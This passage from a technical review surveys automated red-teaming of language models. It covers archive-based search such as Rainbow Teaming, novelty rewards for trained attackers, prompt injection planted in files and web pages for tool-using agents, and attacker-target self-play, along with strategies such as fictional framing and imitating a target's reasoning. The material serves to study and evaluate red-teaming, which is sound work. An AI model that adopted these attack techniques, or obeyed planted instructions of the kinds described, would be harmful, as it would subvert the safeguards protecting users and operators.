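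However, flow networks also have a different objective, so their advantage may not come from stored attacks. The further gains from resetting the attacker and retraining the target show that the original attacker missed failures within its reach, but not that detachment was the cause. Detachment requires the attacker to have come close to those failures and then drifted away, and it may never have come near them.

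Two other systems work better with a memory of past attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an agent that picks combinations of known attacks and records which ones worked. Without that memory, its success rate fell by 26 percentage points and its costs rose. The attacker in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks up past successful strategies that resemble its current task. To keep it from relying on a few dominant strategies, its developers also gave it a random one from a separate pool 30% of the time, which improved variety and success. Neither result shows that an attacker without memory had lost the ability to produce attacks it once found, though, because memory can help for other reasons.

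A direct test for detachment would start from an attack that worked early in training but that the attacker no longer generates. The test would check that the attack still works, then restart the search from it to see whether new failures turn up nearby. None of these results comes from such a test, so detachment in attackers remains a plausible inference.

### One attack per cell

An archive makes the question less pressing, because the search can return to an old attack even if the attacker can no longer produce it. Go-Explore used an archive to return to places in a game. Most archives of attacks follow a related method called MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites is a form of quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods that look for a collection of solutions that are each good and differ from one another.

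MAP-Elites divides the possible solutions into a grid by features that a person has chosen. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with that combination of features. The program picks a stored solution, changes it, scores the result and finds its cell. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution, the program stores the new one there.

A solution therefore competes only with others of its own kind. Suppose one row of the grid is for stories and another is for translations. A story that always extracts the recipe cannot displace a translation that works half the time. The translation stays available as a starting point, and keeping it there doesn't require any reward to stay high.

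Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this to language models. Their main grid had ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, which made 100 cells. Each round went as follows:

1. The program drew a stored attack at random and chose a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current attacks were weak.
2. A language model, the mutator, rewrote the attack for the new category of harm and then for the new style.
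3. The program discarded the result if its wording was too close to the attack it came from. This removed about 24% of the rewrites.
4. The target replied, and a judge compared that reply with the reply to the attack already in the cell. The more harmful one kept the place.

The judge compared pairs of replies because a numerical score has a maximum. Once an attack scores 1, no other attack can score higher, so the cell stops improving.

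After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and 98% worked against two less guarded models. Rewriting alone produced these attacks, without any need to train an attacker.

A version that ignored the archive and wrote every attack from scratch had a lower success rate than the full method, as did a version that rewrote attacks only within their own cell. An attack from one cell was evidently a useful starting point for another. The archive also helped in a harmless task, where the search looked for trivia questions that Llama 2 would answer wrongly. With the archive, the search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% without it, and the questions shared fewer word sequences (a SelfBLEU of 0.50 against 0.60).

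This is the best evidence here that returning to old finds helps an attacker. It doesn't show that an archive fixes detachment, because the version without the archive had no novelty reward to run out.

### What a full grid can hide

An archive can fill a hundred cells without holding a hundred different attacks. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check on wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became more alike (SelfBLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79) because the search copied its most effective prompts into many cells. They note that such copying can reveal a failure that does not depend on the category. But a developer who counted full cells would see no difference between the archives built with and without the check.

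The copies could spread because the program filed each attack under the cell it was meant for, without checking that it belonged there. For example, an attack filed under role play might not contain any role play. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method partly because a classifier might put attacks in the wrong cells.

An archive also preserves the judge's mistakes. An attack that wins its cell because the judge misjudged a reply stays there until another attack beats it, and meanwhile it can become the starting point for attacks in other cells. In a cybersecurity version of the experiment, an automated judge counted every stored attack as a success against all four targets, while human experts accepted 80% to 94%. In another test, with 1,000 attacks aimed at 100 specific harmful requests, one classifier counted 66 successes and another counted 8.

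Samvelyan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 attacks from twelve of their archives. Its failure rate on 300 attacks from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the attacks in the new archive worked. The 300 held-out attacks came from the same method and the same original target as the training attacks, so the 0.3% was a poor guide to what a new search could find.

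### Covering more of the grid

Later systems keep the grid and change what happens inside it. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains attackers instead of rewriting prompts. Its grid has 14 categories of harm and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Four attackers based on GPT-2 share the styles between them, and in each training step an attacker receives a category and a style to aim for. Its reward for an attack is:

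reward = P(category) · P(style) · P(harmful)

The three factors are a judge's estimates that the reply falls in the requested category, that the attack has the requested style, and that the reply is harmful. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the reward is their product, 0.65. If the attacker returns to the style it uses most and the second factor drops to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.08. The attackers also train on stored attacks, and each cell has its own store, so many successes in one cell cannot displace the few examples in another.

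The researchers measured coverage, the share of cells that contain at least one attack, over five runs per method:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, rerun | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Success and KL penalty only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Flow network | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-diversity training | 96% | 98% | 98% |

In this comparison, a judge sorted every attack after the attacker wrote it. Rainbow Teaming's low figures may partly reflect attacks that fell outside their intended cells, although the rerun could also have been weaker than the original.

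Coverage overstates success because a cell counts as filled even if its best attack does poorly. Dividing each method's total harmfulness score by its number of filled cells gives averages of about 0.69 for the new method and 0.70 for the flow network on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen. The new method filled many more cells, with attacks of roughly the same strength.

Much of the gain comes from telling the attacker which cell to aim for. Before any reinforcement learning, an attacker trained to imitate examples labelled with their cells covered 75% to 83% of the grid, about as much as the fully trained flow network. In tests on three smaller targets, adding the separate stores to a group of otherwise ordinary attackers also improved both coverage and the total score, and adding the instructions improved both further.

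Since the method trains on a judge's labels, it could have learned that judge's quirks. The researchers therefore relabelled the styles with a language model they had not used in training. The total score fell by 2% to 10% but stayed well above the flow network's on all three targets. The new labels still used the same eleven styles, so this check provides little evidence about attacks that fit none of them.

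*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed the limit of one attack per cell and keeps every attack that a judge considers at least 60% likely to have drawn an unsafe reply. Against one target, it collected 10,418 attacks, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, and both methods had a diversity score of 0.84 (1 minus SelfBLEU, calculated from single words).

That equality is less impressive than it looks, because Dang and colleagues calculated SelfBLEU, which is slow to compute for large sets, only for the best attack in each cell. The score of 0.84 leaves out the other ten thousand attacks, which might be close variations on a few.

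Part of the improvement in success rate may come from a weak baseline. On one set of starting prompts, 87% of the stored attacks worked against that target, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming. But Dang and colleagues ran both methods with a three-billion-parameter mutator, while Samvelyan and colleagues had used one with 70 billion parameters. In the rerun, Rainbow Teaming succeeded less than half the time against Llama 3.1, far below the 92% it had originally achieved against Llama 3.

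On HarmBench, RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% across twelve models, ahead of the 77.2% of the best earlier method, AutoDAN-Turbo. It did worst on GPT-4.1 Nano, the newest model in the study, where it reached only 6.0% while AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5%. Dang and colleagues suggest that their system, which had no warm-up phase in this test, had too little chance to build on earlier finds.

### Failures that have no cell

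People choose the rows and columns before the search begins, so the grid covers only the kinds of attack they have thought of. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation, and so do Dang and colleagues. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* says that its method accepts any other set of categories, but leaves open how much the results depend on the choice.

A grid for the cooking assistant might have rows for stories, translations and false claims of authority. If the assistant forgets its instructions in very long conversations, no row describes that failure. A search restricted to single messages would never find it. If a broader search did find it, a judge that must pick one of the existing styles would give the attack the nearest label, perhaps "story". The archive would then discard it if an ordinary story in the same cell scored higher. A developer could see every cell filled and conclude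 that the search had been thorough.

The cells may also divide the failures wrongly. The story and the translation exploit the same gap, but coverage would count them as two separate failures.

The problem has persisted. *AutoPI* (November 2026), a study of prompt injection, describes Rainbow Teaming's grid as "hand-defined", but its own search also follows a taxonomy of techniques. It adds that Google's red teaming of Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but that Google has not published the categories it uses or any coverage figures.

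One response is to let a program learn the features. Paolo (2022), in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, developed a method that compresses observations of simulated agents into a few numbers and searches for behaviour that differs in those numbers. It worked in three environments, but a person still had to choose when to take the observation. For attacks, a learned grid would have the same weakness as an embedding. Padding varies widely between attacks, so a program that learns the main differences between texts could easily build its grid around padding.

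### Using tool calls as cells

If the target is an agent that uses tools, the cells can come from a record of what it did. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, January 2026) adapted Go-Explore to such an agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and could handle files, run commands, send email and use the web. The researchers planted malicious instructions in some of the files. The search saved each conversation state that counted as new and returned to rarely visited states to try different user messages.

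The simplest state description used only the names of the tools the agent had called. Reading a file and then sending an email was one state, whatever the file or the email contained. The most detailed description added the tools' inputs and outputs and the last three messages. This separated requests that the agent had refused in the same way, which would otherwise have shared a cell. But it also made almost every rewording a new state, much as very fine image cells did in Pitfall.

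Bhatt and colleagues distinguish alerts from verified attacks. An alert means a detector noticed something suspicious, and 70% to 90% of alerts were false. In a verified attack, planted text leads directly to a dangerous action that succeeds. They report that the search using tool names found all six verified attacks in this comparison, while the search using finer descriptions found none. They conclude that simple descriptions work better.

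The evidence for that conclusion is thin. All six attacks come from one 150-second run with one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) and a prompt-injection filter switched on. The published list of 28 runs contains no matching run with a finer description. The study's tables also give inconsistent figures for the successful run, 10 alerts in 150 seconds in one table and 12 alerts in 90 seconds in another.

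The proper comparison used five seeds for each of two descriptions, or ten runs of 90 seconds without the filter. It counted alerts, not verified attacks:

| Seed | 42 | 123 | 456 | 789 | 1337 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Full description | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The full description did better by this measure, but only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both averages are exactly 1.75. Elsewhere the study lists a run with the full description, the same seed and the same 16 alerts, none of which turned out to be a real attack. The table mainly supports another of Bhatt and colleagues' conclusions, that the choice of seed mattered more than the choice of description.

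The same caution applies to their finding that extra rewards are harmful. They added bonuses for new states, alerts and verified attacks. With the full description, alerts fell from 16 to 1 and tool calls from 84 to 7. With tool names, alerts rose from 2 to 18, but none was a real attack. These figures all come from single runs with seed 42, which gave the least typical results of any seed.

The study also does not show whether the archive helped, because it did not test the search without one. Its table of alternatives gives only typical ranges from the literature for manual testing, random inputs and program analysis. Bhatt and colleagues state that they did not run those methods themselves.

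They also ran up to 100 independent searches with different seeds. Without the filter, 20 searches were enough to find four types of attack. Running 100 searches found 54 attacks, all of the same four types.

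## Does comparing strategies instead of wording help?

An archive can store a new strategy separately only if someone has already defined a cell for it. Beutel and colleagues tried to reward new strategies without listing them in advance. They compared attacks by their embeddings after removing the part that describes an attack's goal, so that the rest should describe its method. Bullwinkel and colleagues later called for a signal of this kind, based on strategy instead of random variation in wording.

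### Goals with their own grading questions

The method starts by producing many different goals, whether or not anyone knows how to achieve them. For prompt injection, Beutel and colleagues showed a language model a few examples and asked for 200 more. Each goal pairs an instruction, such as persuading the user to exercise every day, with a criterion, in this case that the reply urges daily exercise. For unsafe responses, they had a model extract a goal and a criterion from each conversation in a published collection of people's attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

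The criterion becomes a yes-or-no question for a language model, and the success score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes". The criteria have to be narrow, because if the question were only whether the reply explains how to commit a crime, an attacker could meet hundreds of goals by getting instructions for the same crime every time.

The attacker receives a goal and a plain example attack that usually doesn't work. It gets a higher reward if the embedding of its first attempt is close to the example's. The examples differ from one another, so this reward also keeps attacks on different goals from becoming too similar.

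### Several attempts at each goal

In training, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal. After each one, it receives a message that reports whether the attack succeeded, warns it if the attack was too similar to earlier ones, and asks for a different one. From the second attempt on, a reward for being different replaces the reward for staying close to the example:

difference = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier attempt at this goal

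The history therefore starts empty for every goal and never holds more than four attacks in training. Because the formula uses the highest similarity rather than the average, one earlier copy is enough to remove the reward for a repeat. But it never compares attacks on different goals, so an attacker could learn five tricks, use them in the same order for every goal and still score well.

The actual reward depends on how an attempt's difference score compares with the scores in the rest of its training batch. An attempt with an average score earns 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an attempt 0.1 above the average earns 0.92, whether that average is 0.2 or 0.8. If all the attempts become more alike, the average one still earns 0.5.

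### Removing the goal from the embedding

Attempts at the same goal share a subject, which makes their embeddings similar even when their strategies differ. The attacker could also make an attempt look new by drifting to another subject. To deal with both problems, Beutel and colleagues subtract the goal before comparing attacks:

φ_style = φ − φP, with P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

Here φ is the attack's embedding, written as a row of numbers. The columns of Q are perpendicular directions that span the embeddings of all the example attacks in the batch. Multiplying φ by P gives the part of the embedding that lies along those directions, and the method treats this part as the attack's goal. The remainder, φ_style, is supposed to represent the attack's style or tactics.

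Suppose an embedding has only three numbers and the first one represents the goal. Removing the goal then means setting the first number to zero.

| Pair of attacks | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals, same style: (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.28 | 1 |
| Same goal, different styles: (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Near-copies: (1, 0.01, 0) and (1, 0, 0.01) | 0.9999 | 0 |

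The first pair could be two bedtime stories, one about soup and the other about a landing checklist. They look very different but become identical once the subject is removed. The second pair could be a story and a translation request, both aimed at getting the soup recipe. The projection works as intended in both cases.

The third pair shows a weakness of cosine similarity. It ignores the length of a vector, so once the large shared part is removed, the comparison depends entirely on the tiny parts that remain. Two almost identical attacks can then count as completely different in style.

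### Results for unsafe responses

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. Beutel and colleagues trained each kind of attacker three times and gave it ten attempts at each of 654 new goals. In the table, a higher diversity score means more variety. "Success" is measured with a general moderation classifier, and the last column uses the grading question for the specific goal.

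| | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success | Success on the specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 | – |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Specific goals, single attempts in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Several attempts, overall difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.03 |
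| Several attempts, style difference (full method) | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.03 |

By these measures, the full method's attacks were much more varied than the curiosity-driven attacker's. The two success rates are hard to compare because the curiosity runs differed so much from one another.

The full method got the target to produce output the classifier flagged 79% of the time, but the last column shows that it achieved the goal it had been given only 3% of the time. As an earlier section explained, averaging the two success scores let every version score well without achieving the goal, but the versions trained on several attempts achieved it less often than the single-attempt version did. This may be because the reward for staying close to the example applies only to the first attempt. After that, the attacker gets more reward for moving away from what it has already written, and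 only half of the success score depends on the goal.

The published examples fit this explanation. By the tenth attempt, both multi-attempt versions were generating questions about crimes unrelated to either of the two goals shown, and the version rewarded for overall difference generated almost the same question for both goals. The projection doesn't prevent this drift because it removes only the directions spanned by the examples in the batch. An unrelated subject can therefore remain in the embedding and count as a new style.

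The grading questions also added little variety in this task. In a further test with one run per version, an attacker that had the grading questions but was not rewarded for staying close to the example behaved much like plain reinforcement learning. Most of the gain in the single-attempt version seems to have come from keeping each attack near a different example.

### Results for prompt injection

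The grading questions were much more useful for prompt injection, where no general classifier can judge success. For example, mentioning a capital city is a failure only if the user didn't ask for it. The goals were mostly harmless, such as adding a link or a phrase to a reply. Beutel and colleagues trained the attackers on instructions planted in web pages, then tested them on 1,102 new goals with instructions planted in the output of other tools.

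| | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success on the specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Specific goals, single attempts in training | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Several attempts, overall difference | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Several attempts, style difference (full method) | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

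Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, with hardly any loss of overall diversity. This is the paper's best evidence for giving each goal its own question. The evidence for the style reward is weaker, because its lead over the single-attempt version (0.62 against 0.56) is well within the variation between runs.

These averages also don't quite measure what the reward was for, because the paper computes diversity among attacks on different goals at the same attempt number, then averages the results over the ten attempts. An attacker that writes the same text ten times for each goal can still score well if its texts differ between goals. The single-attempt version nearly did this in the published examples, yet its style diversity was 0.56. When Beutel and colleagues plotted diversity by attempt number, it rose over the ten attempts for the multi-attempt versions but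 not for the others.

### Does the remaining style contain the strategy?

Subtracting the goal from the embedding leaves everything else, which may include the strategy but also tone, formatting and padding. The reward does not distinguish between these, and tone is easier to change than strategy.

The published injections suggest that the attacker mostly changed its tone. With the style reward, it usually began by politely asking the assistant to put the extra item at the start of its reply. By the tenth attempt it was curt and added slangy remarks like those described earlier, but it usually still asked for the item to come before the main answer. Beutel and colleagues say these examples highlight the value of the style measure, because the text changes more between attempts than it does in the other versions. A developer looking for new failure modes would probably count most of these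 attempts as one strategy in two tones. The paper shows attempts at only a few goals, so other attacks may have varied more.

The projection may also remove some of the strategy, because the example attacks it uses to represent goals have a style of their own. Several, for instance, open by addressing any AI that reads the page. If another attack opens the same way, the projection can remove that part of its embedding along with the goal.

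Before reinforcement learning, the attacker had the highest style diversity in both tables even though it often copied its example almost word for word, which is another reason for caution. The near-copies in the worked case suggest how this could happen. If an attack is almost identical to its example, the projection removes nearly all of it, and the style score compares the small differences that are left.

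Each multi-attempt version also did best on the measure it was trained on. For unsafe responses, the version rewarded for overall difference led on overall diversity by 0.15 to 0.14, and the one rewarded for style led on style diversity by 0.48 to 0.38. Beutel and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works as intended. It does show that the reward influenced the attacker, but Wen and colleagues trained attackers that greatly improved their scores on the rewarded measure while keeping the same underlying strategy. A fairer test would use a measure that neither version was trained on, such as having human readers count the strategies.

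### Asking a language model whether the strategy is new

A language model might be able to separate strategy from tone even if embeddings can't. For one of the rewards they tested, Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini two attacks and asked whether the attacks relied on different strategies, with 1 for the same and 0 for different. The prompt didn't define "strategy" or include an instruction to ignore irrelevant text.

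The attacker trained on this reward drove its similarity score to zero, but the earlier comparison of rewards showed that padding could lower GPT-4o-mini's score almost as far. GPT-4o-mini also gave a score of zero to the bare requests, which had no attack added and differed mainly in what they asked for. It evidently counted a change of goal as a change of strategy, the mistake that removing the goal from the embedding is meant to prevent. An attacker could therefore earn this reward without learning any new strategy.

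A more careful prompt might do better. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, used one to train models on mathematics, physics and medical problems. For each problem, the model in training writes eight solutions, and a larger model from the same family sorts them into groups. Its instructions are to state its criteria first and to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are completely distinct. The usual GRPO training signal is then divided according to the size of the group:

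signal = (1 / f^α) · (r − μ) / σ

Here r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over the eight solutions, and f is the number of solutions in the same group. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly rarity counts.

The same rule could train an attacker. Suppose it makes eight attempts to get the soup recipe. Six are stories, of which five work. A translation request also works, and a false claim of authority fails. With α = 1, the signals are:

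| Attack | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Each successful story | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Successful translation | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Failed story | −1.73 | −0.29 |
| Failed claim of authority | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The translation now gets six times as strong a push as each successful story, as intended. But the failed claim of authority also gets six times the penalty of the failed story, because the weight applies to failures too. This could be a serious drawback in red teaming, where a new strategy may fail many times before the attacker learns to use it well. Applying the weight only to successes would avoid this problem.

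The method did help with reasoning problems. Hu and colleagues measured the chance of finding at least one correct answer, averaged over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.160 after training with the weighting.

To check whether the strategies differed, people compared the model's correct solutions to 20 problems with a list of known human methods. In 32 attempts, the trained model covered more of these methods than the original model on four problems, including a geometry problem where it found all five methods and the original found two. The two models covered the same number on the other 16. This is better evidence than a diversity score, but most problems showed no difference, and the comparison didn't include a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

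Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can group solutions wrongly and that the method measures rarity only among solutions to the same problem. The method keeps no record of earlier solutions, so an attacker trained this way could alternate between the same two strategies forever. The success check is also much more reliable in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, than in red teaming.

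### Labels from a fixed list

A list of named strategies lets researchers compare attacks across a whole run. Tava used seven strategy descriptions and labeled each successful attack with the one whose embedding was closest. Training on success alone raised the share of hypothetical or fictional framings from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The share of requests for the content in another form, such as a translation or code, fell from 53% to 16%. A drop in average distance would not have shown which strategy was becoming dominant.

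The labels are much less useful for finding new strategies. An attack was meant to be labeled "Other" if its similarity to every description was below 0.25, but none of the successes in those updates were. With a threshold that low, an unfamiliar strategy would probably get the name of a familiar one. An attack that combines two strategies also gets only one label. And Tava used the same embedding model for the labels and the diversity measure, so the model's errors could affect both.

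There is little direct evidence on whether such labels are stable. The relabelling test in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* changed the total score only modestly, so broad categories may be fairly consistent from one judge to another, though consistent labels can still be wrong. The experiment with GPT-4o-mini also suggests that labels that are reliable on ordinary attacks may be unreliable on attacks trained to change them.

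### Variety without a novelty reward

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) still separates finding goals from making attacks work, but drops the novelty reward. It targets agents that use tools. A language model first lists specific harmful outcomes that an agent's tools make possible, such as leaking a password. It then writes several test cases for each outcome, and is given the earlier ones so that it can vary them. The attacker makes these cases more persuasive with strategies from a fixed library, such as urgency and appeals to authority, and revises them based on the agent's responses.

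Its reward covers success, output format and faithfulness to the original test case. The faithfulness part checks that the attacker has kept the same kind of risk, harmful outcome, intent and sequence of tools. This addresses the drift in the multi-attempt experiments, where attackers strayed from their goals. It also gives the attacker no incentive to pad its attacks just to make them look different.

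Zhou and colleagues report that the starting test cases covered 2 to 2.5 times as many harmful outcomes and tool sequences as those from simpler methods. Training also more than doubled the success rate of an attacker with 8 billion parameters, raising it above that of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The coverage figures describe the cases before the attacker revises them, so they don't measure how many different failures it later found. Because the strategy library is fixed, the attacker can combine known strategies in new ways, but its reward doesn't encourage it to invent new ones.

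## Can novelty be defined by what the target does?

The attacker writes its own attacks, so it can raise any novelty score that depends only on their text. It has less control over the target, so a novelty reward could instead depend on the target's reply, the kind of harm that results, or whether the attack still works after the target has learned to resist earlier ones.

Suppose the cooking assistant protects secrets only against direct questions, so it has already given away its recipe in a bedtime story. Its owner also wants to keep a price list secret. The table shows how these definitions treat four other successful attacks. "The repair" means training the assistant to protect its secrets against indirect questions too.

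| New attack | Same gap as the story? | New reply? | New kind of harm? | Works after the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairy tale that recites the recipe | Yes | Hardly | No | No |
| A French translation of the recipe | Yes | Yes, in wording | No | No |
| A bedtime story that recites the price list | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A plain request for the recipe after a very long conversation | No | No | No | Yes |

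Only the last attack exposes a second failure mode, but neither its reply nor its harm looks new. Using the repair to classify the attacks gives the right answer for all four, but only because the example assumes the repair closes exactly one gap.

### Rewarding varied replies

The smallest change to a novelty reward is to compare the target's replies instead of the attacks. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) still compared attacks, but used the target's embeddings of them, so two attacks counted as different if the target represented them differently. The attacker, a version of GPT-2, received one reward when a classifier labelled the target's reply harmful and another for the cosine distances between the embeddings of the attacks in a batch.

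Without the distance reward, the attacker wrote little except the words "would" and "you" to GPT-2-xl, a larger model from the same family, and got no toxic replies. With it, 31% of the replies counted as toxic, compared with less than 1% of the text GPT-2-xl wrote unprompted. In a second experiment, where the goal was to make GPT-3 write false statements, the attacker without the distance reward wrote the same prompt 61 times in 100.

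The attacks still became repetitive. In one run against GPT-3, all the published attacks are about Republicans accusing someone, and in the other they all begin with Obama. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some collapse remained, possibly because the reward compared attacks only within a batch, so the attacker could write the same moderately varied batch at every step.

Hong and colleagues used this method as a baseline and describe it as rewarding varied replies from the target. The method's original paper describes embeddings of the attacks, so the baseline may not match it exactly. In both kinds of task, the baseline's attacks were less varied than those of the curiosity-driven attacker. Hong and colleagues explain that the reward favors prompts that draw varied replies, and the attacker may already have used those prompts many times.

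That is a fault if the aim is to collect different prompts. If the aim is to find new failures, whether it is a fault depends on why the replies vary. A single form of question might lead the target into several distinct failures, and reusing it would then be efficient. It might also expose one failure that the target words slightly differently each time. Hong and colleagues compared the variety of the attacks but not of the replies, so their result does not distinguish these cases. Their own reward has the opposite weakness, because an attacker can earn it with many different prompts that all draw the same offensive sentence.

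### Is the target a noisy television?

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same attack can produce a different reply each time. An attacker rewarded for new replies could therefore get rewarded for repeating one prompt. It would get the most reward from prompts that allow the widest range of replies, such as a request for a random poem.

This noise is easier to remove than the noise in a maze, because a red team can send the same attack several times and measure how much the replies vary. Let d(x, x′) be the average distance between replies to attack x and replies to attack x′, and let d(x, x) be the average distance between separate replies to the same attack. A corrected measure of novelty is:

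novelty = d(x, x′) − ½ · d(x, x) − ½ · d(x′, x′)

If the embeddings have length 1 and the measure is cosine distance, this equals half the squared distance between the average embeddings of the replies to the two attacks. In the following example, replies to the bedtime story differ from one another by 0.3, replies to the poem request by 0.8, and replies to a new attack by 0.1.

| Comparison | Average distance | Corrected novelty |
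|---|---|---|
| Bedtime story and its repeat | 0.3 | 0 |
| Poem request and its repeat | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bedtime story and the new attack | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Repeating the poem request earns more than finding the new attack before the correction, but only the new attack earns anything afterward. The correction requires several replies for every attack. Neither of the two studies tested such a correction or checked how much of its attackers' novelty came from chance.

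One could also make the target always choose its most likely word, as Tava did. This removes most of the randomness without extra queries, but it can hide failures that occur only occasionally in normal use.

Neither remedy stops the attacker from dictating part of the reply, so it can move its padding there from the attack. It can ask the assistant to name a particular planet before reciting the recipe, and change the planet each time. The replies then differ on average, so the correction doesn't remove the difference.

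### Kinds of harm and kinds of action

A coarser measure ignores wording and gives each failure a label. The label might be a kind of harm for a chatbot, such as a privacy leak, or an action for an agent that uses tools. *GPT-Red* gives its attacker goals such as stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory. A novelty reward could then be 1/√n, where n is the number of failures found so far with that label.

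A novelty reward based on what the target does is easy to interpret. For example, a developer can see at once that a run produced forty leaks and no deletions. If the labels are actions, a program can often check them in the agent's records. Rewording the attack, padding it or changing its tone then earns no reward unless the action changes too.

Someone has to write the list first, which is also a disadvantage of an archive's grid. Casper and colleagues argue that red teaming adds little if developers can already recognise a failure automatically, because they could filter out such text. They therefore start with ordinary output from the target rather than a list. They group similar sentences by the target's internal activations and sample evenly from the groups. People then read the sample and decide which labels it needs.

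The researchers had planned to sort GPT-3's statements into true and false, but when they read them, they found that many were opinions or too vague to be either. They added a third label, "neither", which covered 18% of 20,000 statements.

They also trained an attacker against a classifier built from an existing dataset labeled only "true" or "false". This classifier labeled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, and 95% of its replies to the attacks. But the replies did not tend to be untrue. Most were toxic descriptions of violence that made no factual claim, and the classifier had no label for them. The existing data also came from a different source, so the missing label may not fully explain the result.

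The results with the longer list of three labels were also inconclusive. The share of replies classified as obviously false rose from 30% to 74%, but the classifier had recognised only 44% of the false statements in its validation test. The published replies are mostly garbled fragments about American politics, a subject almost absent from the false statements that people had labelled. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had generalised, but it could also have repeatedly made the same mistake on unfamiliar material.

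Another problem is that labels describe an attack's result without identifying the weakness that caused it. Three of the attacks published in *GPT-Red* are meant to steal company data, redirect payments and steal credentials, respectively. All three contain text that imitates the target's reasoning, so the target may treat planted instructions as if it had generated them. Counting harms would credit the attacker with three discoveries, although one weakness could explain them all.

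An attacker could exploit this. Suppose an agent can take ten harmful actions and the novelty reward treats each combination of them as a separate kind of failure, making 1,023 kinds in total. An attacker with one technique that makes the agent obey any instruction could earn the full reward for every kind by changing only which actions it asks for.

### Does the attack survive a repair?

A developer can define novelty without a list by training the target to resist the attacks found so far and counting a later attack as new if it still works. Yun and colleagues' Active Attacks uses this definition, so its attacker has to keep finding new attacks, and the method needs no measure of similarity.

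*GPT-Red* applies the same pressure continuously, through self-play. The attacker and a population of targets train at the same time, and each round has these steps:

1. **Set the task.** The program chooses a target, an ordinary task for it, a place where the attacker may insert text (such as one search result), and a harmful goal.
2. **Try drafts.** The attacker sends draft attacks to the target and sees what it does with them. It often also receives a judge's feedback and the probabilities that the target assigned to its words.
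3. **Submit one attack.** The program discards the drafts, checks that the final attack obeys the rules, and inserts it into the task.
4. **Reward both sides.** The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The target earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

OpenAI started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The paper lists diversity among its aims, but the rewards it describes depend only on success and on following the rules, with no explicit reward for novelty.

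OpenAI reports that the attacker's success rate against a target rose as it found a strategy, dipped as the target learned to resist, and recovered when the attacker found another, as one would expect from repeated repairs. Early in training, the attacker used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions, and later it imitated the target's reasoning. On one set of tasks, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target. This is some evidence that the attacker did not forget its old strategies, although it does not show that it could still produce all of them.

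### Why one target may not be enough

Repairing a single target did not keep the attacks varied. In OpenAI's preliminary self-play experiments with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. In smaller studies by Bullwinkel and colleagues and by Tava, attackers also narrowed their range of attacks while training alongside one target. The main contrast is therefore between using one target and using many, and it appears within OpenAI's own work.

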